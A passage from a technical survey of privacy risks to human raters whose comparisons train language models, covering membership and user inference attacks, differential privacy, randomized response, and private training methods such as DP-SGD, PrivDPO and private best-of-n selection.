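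A reward model offers no such protection to data used at other stages of training. Developers often fine-tune a language model on example answers before they use any comparisons. In one of Pappu and colleagues' experiments, a model memorized 319 programs at that stage. It could still reproduce 43% to 47% of them after reinforcement learning that did not use those programs. Prompts can also leak, because the language model processes them during reinforcement learning. However, the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of them even after 70 passes through the data. Prompt leakage matters mainly for chatbot users, who write their own prompts.

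Membership inference may still work when memorization is low. A model that cannot recite a comparison may still give the answer the rater preferred a slightly higher probability than it would have without training on that comparison. Memorization also does not measure whether someone could recover the rater's choice, which may be the only private part of the record.

### Reward models

The low figures for PPO apply only to the final language model. The reward model trains directly on the comparisons, so it could leak as much as a language model trained by direct preference optimization, and perhaps more, though direct evidence is scarce.

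Pappu and colleagues took about 3,000 programs that open a file, and in half of them replaced the file path with an invented one that looked personal, such as a path containing someone's name. They labeled these programs as good and the rest as bad. Reward models trained on the labeled programs scored the good ones clearly higher. A reward model that hadn't trained on them scored both kinds nearly the same.

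Anyone who could query these reward models could therefore tell that they had trained on data of this kind, but not necessarily whether they had trained on a particular record. There were only 100 invented paths, each appearing in about 15 programs, so the reward models may have learned to give equally high scores to any program with a personal-looking path, including new ones. A membership test would need such new programs as non-members, but the researchers included none because they only wanted to confirm that the reward models had learned their data.

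For now, PREMIA's figure of 0.52 is not evidence that a developer can safely publish a reward model's weights. With the weights, outsiders could compute exact scores for any pair of answers, and the likelihood-ratio test in the nurse's example requires only those scores.

### From one record to a whole rater

Most raters contribute several comparisons, and weak traces of each may add up. If the traces are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.52 for a single comparison becomes 0.65 for someone with 60 comparisons, roughly the average per person in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. With 400 comparisons, it becomes 0.84. These figures assume the 0.52 reflects a real trace and not chance. They also assume the attacker knows all of the person's comparisons, which is unlikely.

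Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker may not need any of the training records. Their method uses fresh samples of a person's writing that were never in the training data. For each sample, the attacker divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model and takes the logarithm, then averages the results:

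score = average of log[P(sample) in trained model / P(sample) in reference model]

A high average suggests that the trained model has become better at predicting this person in particular. The researchers fine-tuned language models on Reddit comments, news articles and emails from the energy company Enron, and held back 10% of each person's or website's text for the attacker. The attack's success varied, and on some data it was nearly perfect. It worked best against people who supplied a large share of the data or whose writing was unusual. Even a small recurring feature, such as an email signature, could make someone much easier to detect.

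Kandpal and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the language model perfectly matches the mix of people in its training data. One person's average score is then at most their share of the data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. A rater who supplied 60 of Community Alignment's 200,000 comparisons has a share of 0.03%, so their choices would have to be very unusual to produce a noticeable score. Real models can also memorize individual examples, which this simplified model ignores, so real scores may exceed this limit.

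No one appears to have published a test of this kind on raters' comparisons. An attacker could adapt the method by replacing the probability of a person's text with the probability of their choices, but a choice between two answers contains much less information than an email. Chatbot users who write their own prompts are closer to the people Kandpal and colleagues studied. In PRISM, for example, a participant's prompts might reveal a style even where their choices do not. Kandpal and colleagues also found that privacy methods designed to protect single examples only partly protected people with many examples.

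### When members are rare

Even a test with few false alarms can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people contributed comparisons, and a test detects 10% of contributors while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 100 contributors and 99 other people, so only about half of those flagged would have contributed. That share would rise to 99% if half of the 100,000 people had contributed, and fall to 9% if only 100 had.

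Published evaluations tend to use equal numbers of members and non-members. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which reuses Feng and colleagues' approach, takes 1,000 of each, and *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) also balances its test sets. This does not distort the AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of members, but it means the AUC does not show how often an accusation would be correct. Feng and colleagues' main results are also AUCs, which do not show how many comparisons PREMIA could identify with few false alarms.

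Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated LiRA's effectiveness for several other reasons. The models under attack had often overfitted their training data, which developers already try to avoid because it makes models less accurate. Researchers had also set their thresholds using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker would not have. When Jebreel and colleagues corrected for these problems and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, the share of positive results that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much less. Starting from a pre-trained model weakened the attack further.

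Setting a threshold without the target's data is difficult because the real false-positive rate may differ from the intended one. If it were 0.5% instead of 0.1% in the example with 1,000 contributors, the test would wrongly flag 495 people, and only 17% of its positive results would be correct. The flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, so a single run could not reliably identify the most exposed people.

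These experiments used images and shopping records, not preference data. Preference training starts from a pre-trained model, which should help protect raters. But Feng and colleagues' experiments also started from pre-trained models, and the attack on Mistral still reached an AUC of 0.93 on Stack Exchange. The reassessment gives strong reason to distrust individual accusations, but weaker reason to think preference data are safe.

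The base rate also depends on who runs the test. If a stranger tests everyone in a large city, nearly all candidates will be non-members. The nurse's manager, who knows the nurse does rating work and suspects it is for one particular company, might start from a 50% chance. In the earlier example, the nurse's comparison produced a result 16 times as likely if it was in the training data as if it was not. That would raise the manager's estimate from 50% to 94%, but a stranger's from 1% to only 14%. Raters recruited from a small group, such as one clinic's patients, are similarly exposed, because an attacker who knows about the recruitment has few people to consider.

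A negative result would be only weak evidence that someone had not contributed. The test in the example misses 90% of contributors, so a person it did not flag would still have a 0.9% chance of having contributed, compared with 1% before the test.

Jebreel and colleagues found that LiRA's ranking of records by exposure was more stable than its yes-or-no decisions, although the very top of the ranking still varied from run to run. They therefore consider the ranking more useful for auditing. A developer could average the rankings from several training runs to find the comparisons most at risk, then check whether a few raters made a disproportionate share of them.

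## What differential privacy promises a rater

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much one person's data can affect what a developer releases. The limit holds against any membership test, including ones nobody has invented yet. Without it, a developer who tries the existing tests and finds no leak can't rule out that a better test would find one.

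### Why totals can give people away

Publishing only totals can still reveal one person's answer. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers reveals whether X has the trait. Similarly, if 4,213 raters picked answer A on assisted dying and 4,212 raters other than the nurse did, the nurse must have picked A. Refusing to answer suspicious pairs of questions doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal information and such pairs can be very hard to recognize.

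Differential privacy requires randomness. For example, the developer could add a small random number to each total, so that it might report 4,213 whether the true figure is 4,213 or 4,212. What an exact total reveals about someone depends on what the observer already knows, and experts disagree about what to assume. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that random outputs let us ask an easier question, namely how much more likely an output is with the person's true record than with some other record in its place.

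### The definition

A randomized procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

M could be anything from counting votes to training a reward model. D might contain the nurse's choice of A, and D′ her choice of B, with everything else the same. The rule applies in both directions, so neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other, where ε is the privacy budget. If ε were 0, the raters' choices would have no effect on the probability of any output, so their privacy would be perfect but the output would be useless for learning their preferences.

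The guarantee is about the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model. It holds however much computing power an attacker has and whatever other data they have, such as a list of film ratings from another site. It also covers anything someone later calculates from the output, as long as the random numbers stay secret. It does not cover anything else the developer releases. If a developer trains a model with differential privacy and then publishes the raw comparisons with rater codes, a colleague of the nurse can still find her record.

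Bayes' rule turns the definition into a statement about beliefs:

odds after seeing the output = odds before × P(output if she picked A) / P(output if she picked B)

The definition caps the last fraction at e^ε. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* proves that the resulting limit holds for a single protected choice, whatever the observer believed beforehand. The limit covers only what the output reveals through the nurse's own answer, not what an observer may learn about people like her from everyone else's answers.

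| ε | Odds can grow at most | A belief of 10% can rise to | A belief of 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 69% | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and an actual procedure may leak much less, but at ε = 10 the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* reports that theorists often recommend an ε of about 1. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) describe values up to 1 as conservative. They add that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the higher end have not always found meaningful protection.

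Many training methods satisfy a weaker version of the definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The added δ allows other kinds of noise and can give a lower total ε when training takes many steps, but it also permits rare failures. With 10,000 raters and a δ above 1/10,000, a procedure that published one randomly chosen rater's entire record would satisfy the weaker definition. Developers therefore need to set δ far below 1 divided by the number of raters.

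### What the guarantee covers

An ε of 1 means little until the developer specifies the privacy unit, which is what differs between D and D′. The narrowest unit is one preference label, where the prompt and both answers stay the same and only the rater's choice changes. *Private Direct Preference Optimization* uses this unit and assumes that an attacker already knows the text, so the guarantee does not protect a chatbot user's prompt about her own illness.

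A second possible unit is one whole record, including the prompt, the answers and the choice. Protecting the whole record also limits membership inference. In the earlier example, a test result that was 16 times as likely if the nurse's comparison was in the training data raised her manager's estimate from 50% to 94%. If the developer had protected whole records at ε = 1, no test could have produced a ratio above 2.7, and the estimate could not have passed 73%. Protecting only the label sets no such limit, because the two datasets that the guarantee compares both contain the nurse's record and differ only in her choice.

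The broadest unit is everything one rater contributed. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also defines a variant that protects all of a rater's choices but not the text. Near and Darais recommend starting with the whole person and consider the unit more important in many ways than ε. In their taxi-data example, a guarantee for single trips hides any one trip but may not hide where a regular passenger lives. Similarly, a guarantee for single comparisons may hide the nurse's answer to one question about assisted dying but not which way she leans across 50 such questions.

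### Fifty answers at ε = 1

Suppose the nurse contributed 50 answers, each protected at ε = 1. Changing one answer can multiply the probability of an output by at most e, so changing all 50 can multiply it by as much as e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The guarantee for her as a person is therefore only ε = 50. An observer who started with odds of a billion to one against some version of her 50 answers could become practically certain of it while the guarantee still holds.

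Budgets also add up when a developer uses the same data repeatedly. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. This rule, called composition, lets developers track the total privacy loss, but they can't keep releasing new results from the same comparisons indefinitely without weakening the guarantee.

To guarantee ε = 1 for everything the nurse contributed, the developer could give each of her 50 answers a budget of 0.02. If her device randomized each answer separately, it would report the truth only 50.5% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. Zhang, Lei and colleagues use this even split as a baseline and show that it becomes very inefficient when raters contribute many answers. The developer could instead keep only five of her answers and protect each at ε = 1, which would guarantee ε = 5 for her.

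### Who adds the noise

In the central model, a collector holds everyone's true choices and adds noise to the results. Raters have to trust the collector, since the guarantee limits only what people can learn from the released output. An employee with access to the raw data, or a hacker who steals it, can still read the nurse's choices.

In the local model, software on the rater's side adds noise before sending the choice, so the collector never receives the true choice. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that some raters may be unwilling or legally unable to share raw feedback even with the developer. The local model suits such raters, but it requires far more noise overall. For a count of how many of 10,000 raters picked A, a standard central method at ε = 1 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4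 people. With local noise at the same ε, the standard deviation is about 96 people.

### Randomized response

The simplest way to add local noise predates differential privacy. Stanley Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys in which people might lie or refuse to answer a sensitive question. An interviewer gives each person a spinner that points to "Group A" with probability p and otherwise to "Group B." The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A member of either group could answer "yes," so the interviewer can't be sure which group the person belongs to.

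Warner noted that this is mathematically equivalent to stating one's true group with probability p and the wrong one otherwise. With p at 1/2, the answers carry no information, and with p at 1 the survey is an ordinary one. In between, the interviewer can correct for the noise:

estimated share of A = (reported share of A − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

For a choice between two answers, randomized response satisfies ε-differential privacy if p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), because the software is then e^ε times as likely to report the true choice as the false one. At ε = 1, it reports the true choice 73% of the time. In the running example with 10,000 raters, 27% of true choices went to A. The reports would show about 39%, and applying the formula would recover the 27%, apart from random error.

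It is harder to correct the noise in one person's reports. Minority members pick A with probability 0.9, so their reports say A with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 68%. For the majority, who pick A with probability 0.2, the figure is 36%. Each true choice of A multiplied the odds of minority membership by 4.5, but each report of A multiplies them by only 1.9:

| Number of A's seen, with no B's | Chance of minority membership from true choices | From randomized reports at ε = 1 |
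|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 29% |
| 3 | 91% | 43% |

Three reports use a total privacy budget of 3, which would allow an observer's belief that a rater belongs to the minority to rise from 10% to 69%. It reaches only 43% because even a true choice is imperfect evidence of a rater's type. This is better for the rater than 69%, because the observer would still think the rater more likely to belong to the majority.

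The protection weakens as the reports accumulate. Seven A's in a row would bring the estimate back to 91%. A minority member's reports would usually include some B's, so it would take about 21 reports on average to provide as much evidence as three true choices of A. By 50 reports, a typical minority member would have about 34 A's, and an observer could be more than 99.9% sure of her type, which is what she would want to hide. The total of ε = 50 therefore reflects a real loss of privacy in this example, even though each answer had "strong" protection.

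### Conclusions that don't depend on the rater's data

The nurse's neighbour was not a rater, but the developer could infer from her three chatbot choices, with 91% confidence, that she was in the minority. If the developer had learned the value distribution with strong differential privacy for all 10,000 raters, its confidence would still be about 91%, because its estimates of the distribution would still be close and the noise would not have changed her choices.

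Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but differential privacy does not count this as a breach by the study, because her premiums would have risen whether or not the study included her. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to quit. Kifer and colleagues add that a study that ended in 1972 cannot have breached the privacy of a smoker born later, even if its findings have unwelcome implications for that person.

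In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) recounts Dwork's proof that no informative release can achieve this against every observer. Someone who knows only that the nurse agrees with most people in her town could learn her view from an accurate poll of the town, even if she never answered it.

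Differential privacy compares what an observer concludes from a release with what they would have concluded if one person's answer had been different. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 10% or 90% of people in a town would pick A, and so gives a nurse who lives there a 50% chance of picking it. A poll of thousands of residents, including the nurse, is then released at ε = 0.1 and shows that the figure is 90%. The observer's odds that she picked A rise ninefold, although e^0.1 is only about 1.1. But the observer would have reached almost the same conclusion if the pollster had replaced her answer with the opposite one. Kifer and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison, because comparing beliefs before and after a release would make every discovery a privacy violation.

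### Is population-based inference a privacy harm?

The disagreement became public during preparations for the 2020 US census results, which the Census Bureau protected with differential privacy. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 census data. They concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

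Ten experts, including three of the four inventors of differential privacy, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that the result showed the system working as intended. They argued that the predictions reflected a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity. If a voter moved across the country, the prediction could change even though the voter's ethnicity would stay the same. They wrote that treating such inferences as breaches would "define science to be a privacy attack."

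Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that an accurate inference about a person can disclose private information even when it comes from other people's records. They call this "non-independent reasoning" and study how much of it remains possible from answers that satisfy differential privacy. The World Privacy Forum (2024), commenting on the NIST draft, objected to the idea that people "contribute" their data. Companies often sell or trade personal information without the person's knowledge, so a promise about what happens "whether or not you contribute" may not describe a choice that anyone had.

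Defenders and critics can accept the same mathematics. The defenders are right that noise can't block these inferences without destroying the statistics a study is meant to produce. Near and Darais acknowledge that differential privacy doesn't stop people from making inferences about someone, and they advise organizations to check whether its protection matches what people expect. The critics are concerned about what happens to the person afterward, which a correct proof of differential privacy doesn't address.

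The chatbot case also differs from Mary's because the researchers who discovered that smoking causes cancer didn't know who she was. A chatbot developer can learn the value distribution from its raters, record the neighbour's choices and combine the two itself. Under EU law, the neighbour's choices might count as sensitive data even if the population figures came from a perfectly private study. Adding more noise to the raters' data would do little to protect her. If her own device randomized her three choices at ε = 1, the developer's confidence would fall to 43%. Without that randomization, her protection depends on whether the developer keeps her choices and what it is allowed to use them for.

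## Methods for learning from comparisons with differential privacy

A developer can add noise to a rater's stored choice, to the updates that train a model, or to a chatbot's final selection among several answers. Everything after that stage is also protected, but anyone with access to an earlier stage sees unprotected data. The choice of stage also affects how much accuracy is lost at a given ε.

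### Noise on each choice

With randomized response at ε = 1, a rater's software reports the true choice 73% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. If a developer trains a reward model on these reports as if they were true, the flips make every preference look weaker than it is. Suppose answer A scores 2 points above B, so that raters pick A 88% of the time. After the flips, only 68% of reports favor A, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a gap of 0.74. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 0.96. Since no more than 73% of reports can favor A, the fitted gap can never exceed 1, however strongly raters feel. More data reduces the random error in the fitted scores but does not correct this shrinkage.

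Chowdhury and colleagues consider two remedies. One builds the flips into the formula. If the reward model gives A a probability of p, the chance of a report of A is 0.73p + 0.27(1 − p), and training fits that figure to the reports. Their error bound for this version holds only if ε is larger than the biggest possible gap between two answers' scores, which rules out strong privacy. The other remedy works at every ε and changes the penalty that training minimizes:

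corrected penalty = 0.73 × (penalty if the report is true) − 0.27 × (penalty if the report is false)

When ε = 1 and A scores 1 point above B, the ordinary penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The corrected penalty is −0.12 if the report says A and 0.88 if it says B. If the rater chose A, the corrected penalty averages about 0.14 over the random flips, or 46% of the ordinary penalty. The same 46% applies to every comparison at this ε, so the flips no longer bias the scores.

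The flips still make the data noisier. If the reward model scores answers by adding up d weighted features, and it learns from n comparisons, the error in its weights is at most proportional to

(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) × √(d/n)

Without privacy, the error is proportional to √(d/n). Privacy multiplies this error by 2.2 at ε = 1, so matching the accuracy of ordinary training takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons. It takes about 17 times as many at ε = 0.5 and 400 times at ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that no local method can do fundamentally better. These multiples are accurate for questions that split raters evenly, but they are higher for lopsided questions. Measuring a 90 to 10 split as accurately as without privacy takes about 11 times as many reports at ε = 1.

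In the central model, the collector keeps the true choices and adds noise only once. Chowdhury and colleagues add a random term to the total penalty and minimize the sum, which shifts the solution in a random direction. The error from privacy is proportional to 1/(nε) and the ordinary error to 1/√n, so four times as much data cuts the error from privacy to a quarter and the ordinary error to half.

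Simulations with up to 10,000 invented comparisons agreed with this ranking. Training without privacy was the most accurate, followed by the central method and then the local one. However, the simulations set δ at 0.001, which is too large for meaningful protection because it is at least 1 divided by the number of comparisons. The central method's privacy guarantee also applies only if the computer finds the exact minimum, but the simulations used an approximate procedure.

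Protecting richer feedback requires more noise. If raters pick the best of three answers, local software at ε = 1 can report the true choice only 58% of the time, and it reports each of the other two 21% of the time. With nine answers, it can report the true choice only 25% of the time.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues extended the local approach from the reward model to the language model trained with it. They evaluate the language model on its training objective, the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their method fits a reward model to the randomized reports using the formula that accounts for the flips. It then lowers each score according to how uncertain it is, so that training doesn't favor answers that the data barely cover. Finally, it makes each of the starting model's answers more or less likely according to the lowered scores.

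The shortfall from the best possible language model shrinks in proportion to 1/((e^ε − 1)²n). Earlier local methods, judged without the penalty for drifting, had a shortfall proportional to 1/((e^ε − 1)√n). The improvement comes from the penalty, which makes the shortfall scale with the square of the error in the scores. Wu and colleagues also proved a matching lower limit. Their bound holds at every ε, which suggests that the earlier restriction to weak privacy came from the proof and not from the method. Because of the flips, 10,000 randomized comparisons at ε = 1 are still only about as informative as 2,100 true ones.

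### Noise in the gradients

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each of the model's parameters would affect the penalty. The most common private training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits and blurs what each example contributes to that step:

1. Pick a small batch of comparisons and calculate a separate gradient for each.
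2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer. With C at 1, a gradient of length 4 becomes a quarter as long, and one of length 0.5 stays the same.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the result, in proportion to C.
4. Update the model and repeat, keeping track of the total ε.

Clipping limits how far any one comparison can move the model, and noise hides the influence that remains. When the clipped unit is a single comparison, the privacy guarantee covers that comparison's whole record.

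The drawback is that DP-SGD adds noise to all of a language model's billions of parameters. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* tested DP-SGD with direct preference optimization on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion parameters), using Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even at ε = 16, the trained model favored the rater's choice in only 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% after ordinary training. Training also took six times as long because DP-SGD processes each example's gradient separately.

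*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* reports a more favorable result from using DP-SGD to train Pythia-2.8B on the same dataset at ε = 0.5. GPT-4o judged the model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 35.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for training without privacy and 12.1% before any of this training. The settings may therefore explain much of the poor result at ε = 16, since that experiment kept the learning rate and batch size of ordinary training.

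### Protecting everything a rater contributed

Zhang and colleagues (2025) sought a better way to protect all of a rater's choices than splitting ε evenly among the answers and randomizing each one. With an even split, 50 reports that share an ε of 3 would together be worth about 0.045 of a true comparison, by the formula for the value of randomized data. A single report with the full ε of 3 would be worth 0.82, so the developer would learn about 18 times as much by asking one question instead of 50.

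Zhang and colleagues' own method, AUP-RLHF, modifies DP-SGD. It averages the gradients from all of a rater's comparisons, so that each rater contributes one gradient per step. If raters have similar preferences, their average gradients are close together, and the distance between them, τ, shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The noise then only has to be scaled to τ, so it can be much smaller than in ordinary DP-SGD.

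Before each update, the method runs a noisy test of whether most raters' average gradients lie within τ of one another, and stops training if they do not. It then drops any rater whose average is within 2τ of fewer than half the batch, keeps any whose average is within 2τ of at least two-thirds, and decides at random for those in between. It averages the remaining gradients and adds noise proportional to τ. The error from privacy falls as raters contribute more comparisons, whereas it rises if each answer is randomized separately. The upper bound on the error still exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor of d, the number of features.

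This design could exclude a minority's feedback. Suppose 90% of raters belong to one camp and 10% to another, and the camps' averages lie more than 2τ apart. About 82% of pairs would still be close, just above the 80% that the test requires, so training would continue. But each minority rater would be close to only 10% of the batch, and the method would drop them all. With two equal camps, only half the pairs would be close, and training would probably stop. The method therefore suits a developer who wants one reward model for people who broadly agree, and may fail when the aim is to learn how people differ.

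Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B on two tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. They used 2,500 users with 10 comparisons each for the reviews, and 1,800 users with 50 each for the summaries. Neither task was designed to study raters with opposing values. AUP-RLHF did better than the other rater-level methods. For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each method's output with that of the model before preference training. At ε = 3, it preferred no method's summaries more than half the time. With Gemma, it preferred AUP-RLHF's summaries 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. An ε of 8 is a weak formal guarantee, since it allows the odds of a belief about a rater to grow by a factor of almost 3,000.

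The method's advantage over simpler methods also depends on ε. With 50 comparisons per user at ε = 3, it added less than half as much noise as DP-SGD that clips each user's gradient. At ε = 1, both added about the same amount.

### Noise in the loss

*Private Direct Preference Optimization* introduces PrivDPO, a method that relies on how direct preference optimization updates a model. For a given prompt and pair of answers, A and B, a rater's choice of A moves the model's parameters in a direction that makes A more likely relative to B, and a choice of B moves them in the opposite direction. Only the size and sign of this change depend on the rater, so noise is needed only along that direction.

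The size of the push depends on how surprising the choice is. Let ψ be the current model's probability that the rater picks B. A choice of A pushes the model toward A by ψ, and a choice of B pushes it toward B by 1 − ψ, or equivalently toward A by ψ − 1, so the two possible pushes always differ by 1. For example, if the model's implied scores put A ahead by 1 point, ψ is 0.27, and the pushes are 0.27 and −0.73.

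PrivDPO replaces the true push with one of two random values. If the rater picked A, the push toward A becomes

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

When ψ is 0.27 and ε is 1, these values are 0.85 with probability 73% and −1.31 with probability 27%. The average is 0.73 × 0.85 − 0.27 × 1.31, or 0.27, so the update is unbiased. If the rater had picked B, the probabilities would be swapped. Seeing the push can therefore change someone's odds about the choice by a factor of at most 0.73/0.27, which is e.

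The software multiplies the ordinary penalty for each comparison by a random weight, in this case 3.2 or −4.9. It doesn't need to handle separate gradients, so the method works with standard software for large models and adds almost no training time.

Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before preference optimization, but this would reveal the choices. PrivDPO avoids this by training equally on both answers in each comparison at that stage. It can then use each comparison only once in preference optimization, because a second pass would double the comparison's ε.

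The results on Anthropic's dataset show how often the model favored the answer the rater had chosen:

| Model | No privacy | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

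Most results come from a single training run, and accuracy varied by about one percentage point between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Larger models benefited more from PrivDPO. At ε = 0.5, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 65.2% with PrivDPO, compared with 55.5% with uncorrected flips.

Accuracy understates the loss from privacy, because a model can still favor the right answer but by a much narrower margin. For Pythia, the average margin at ε = 1 was half what it was without privacy. When GPT-4.1 compared written answers from PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 with those from ordinary training on this dataset, it preferred PrivDPO's 40% to 49% of the time, depending on which model was trained.

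PrivDPO is closer to randomized response than these comparisons suggest. If software flips each choice at random and training uses Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected penalty, the resulting push on the model, after rescaling, takes the same two values as PrivDPO's, with the same probabilities. The table therefore shows the value of correcting for the flips, not a general advantage over randomized response. Because of the equivalence, raters' own devices could do the flipping, so the developer would never receive the true choices. The developer could also train on the same randomized choices for any number of passes without increasing ε.

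### Can an attacker still guess the choices?

PrivDPO also reports a guessing test, in which an attacker who knows a prompt and both answers uses the trained model to guess which answer the rater preferred. Some guesses would succeed without any leak, so the test measures how much training improved the guesses on pairs from the training data and subtracts the improvement on pairs the model had never seen.

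After ordinary direct preference optimization, this extra advantage was between 7.4 and 9.8 percentage points on three datasets. With PrivDPO, it was at most 0.9 points at ε = 0.5 and 1.0 point at ε = 1. Uncorrected flips gave almost the same protection, with an advantage of at most 0.9 and 1.2 points at the same values of ε.

The result for ordinary training is direct evidence that a model can retain raters' choices as well as the text they judged. The low figures for private training come from one simple attack and are averages over many pairs, so a few raters could be much easier to expose than the averages suggest.

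The test examined each choice separately, and PrivDPO protects only individual labels, so small amounts of leaked information could still add up across a rater's comparisons.

### Noise in the reward model alone

A developer who uses a reward model has two training stages to protect, and adding noise to both would mean splitting either the data or the privacy budget. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add noise only when training the reward model. Later stages don't use the comparisons, so the same guarantee covers them without increasing ε. The developer could even publish the reward model's weights, which would be risky after ordinary training.

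Cho and Sun keep an existing language model fixed and use DP-SGD to train only a small layer on top, which turns the model's features into a score. The privacy guarantee covers the whole record. If the features have a limited size, each comparison's gradient does too, so clipping rarely changes it. In direct preference optimization, gradients can be extremely large when the model assigns an answer a very low probability, and clipping them distorts the training.

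The chatbot then uses the starting model to generate several answers to each prompt and returns the one that the private reward model scores highest. The noise does not affect the starting model's parameters, so it can lead to a poor choice among the answers but cannot make the individual answers worse. If the starting model had already been trained on the same comparisons, the privacy leak from that training would remain.

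Cho and Sun compared their method with two alternatives in simulations with seven features and 1,000 comparisons at ε = 1. When the goal kept the language model close to its starting point, their method fell short of the best possible improvement by 43%. Splitting the data between a private reward model and a private language model fell short by 106%, slightly worse than no preference training, and private direct preference optimization fell short by 480%. When the goal allowed the language model to change more, their method's advantage shrank, and with only 100 comparisons private direct preference optimization did better. Cho and Sun also report that their method outperformed existing private methods in tests with Gemma-2B-IT, a chatbot model, on Anthropic's dataset.

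### Noise when choosing an answer

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) delay adding noise until an answer is chosen. Their simpler method, PrivBoN, scores several answers with a reward model trained without privacy protection, adds random noise to each score and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. The noise has a scale of 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data could change any score. If Δ is 0.1 and ε is 1, an answer that scores 0.2 points above the only alternative before noise is added would be returned 73% of the time.

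This ε covers only one reply, and the budgets of successive replies add up. A second method, PrivITP, examines answers in random order and accepts one with a probability that depends on its noisy score. The privacy budget it uses depends on how soon it stops, so a developer can save the unused part and answer more questions. Neither method protects the reward model's weights, which the developer would have to keep secret.

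Both methods require a reliable value for Δ. Jain and colleagues take it as given, but ordinary neural network training does not guarantee that one person's data has only a small effect on every score. If the developer assumed Δ was 0.1 and the true value were 0.5, the real ε would be five times the stated one.

Adding a little noise to a chatbot's choice of answer can improve it, because a chatbot that always returns the highest-scoring answer tends to pick answers that the reward model has overrated. Jain and colleagues calculated the amount of noise that best counteracts this, and found that privacy does not make the answers worse if it requires no more noise than that. In their example, with Δ at 0.1 and a typical error of 0.35 in the reward model's scores, this condition is met when ε is at least 0.8. The threshold gets lower as the reward model gets worse, since there is less accuracy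 to lose. It also depends on how well the starting model covers good answers, which a developer usually doesn't know. In experiments on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, always returning the highest-scoring answer gave worse results when there were too many answers to choose from, and the private methods avoided this problem. Those tests have correct answers, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would handle contested values.

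### When the prompt needs protection too

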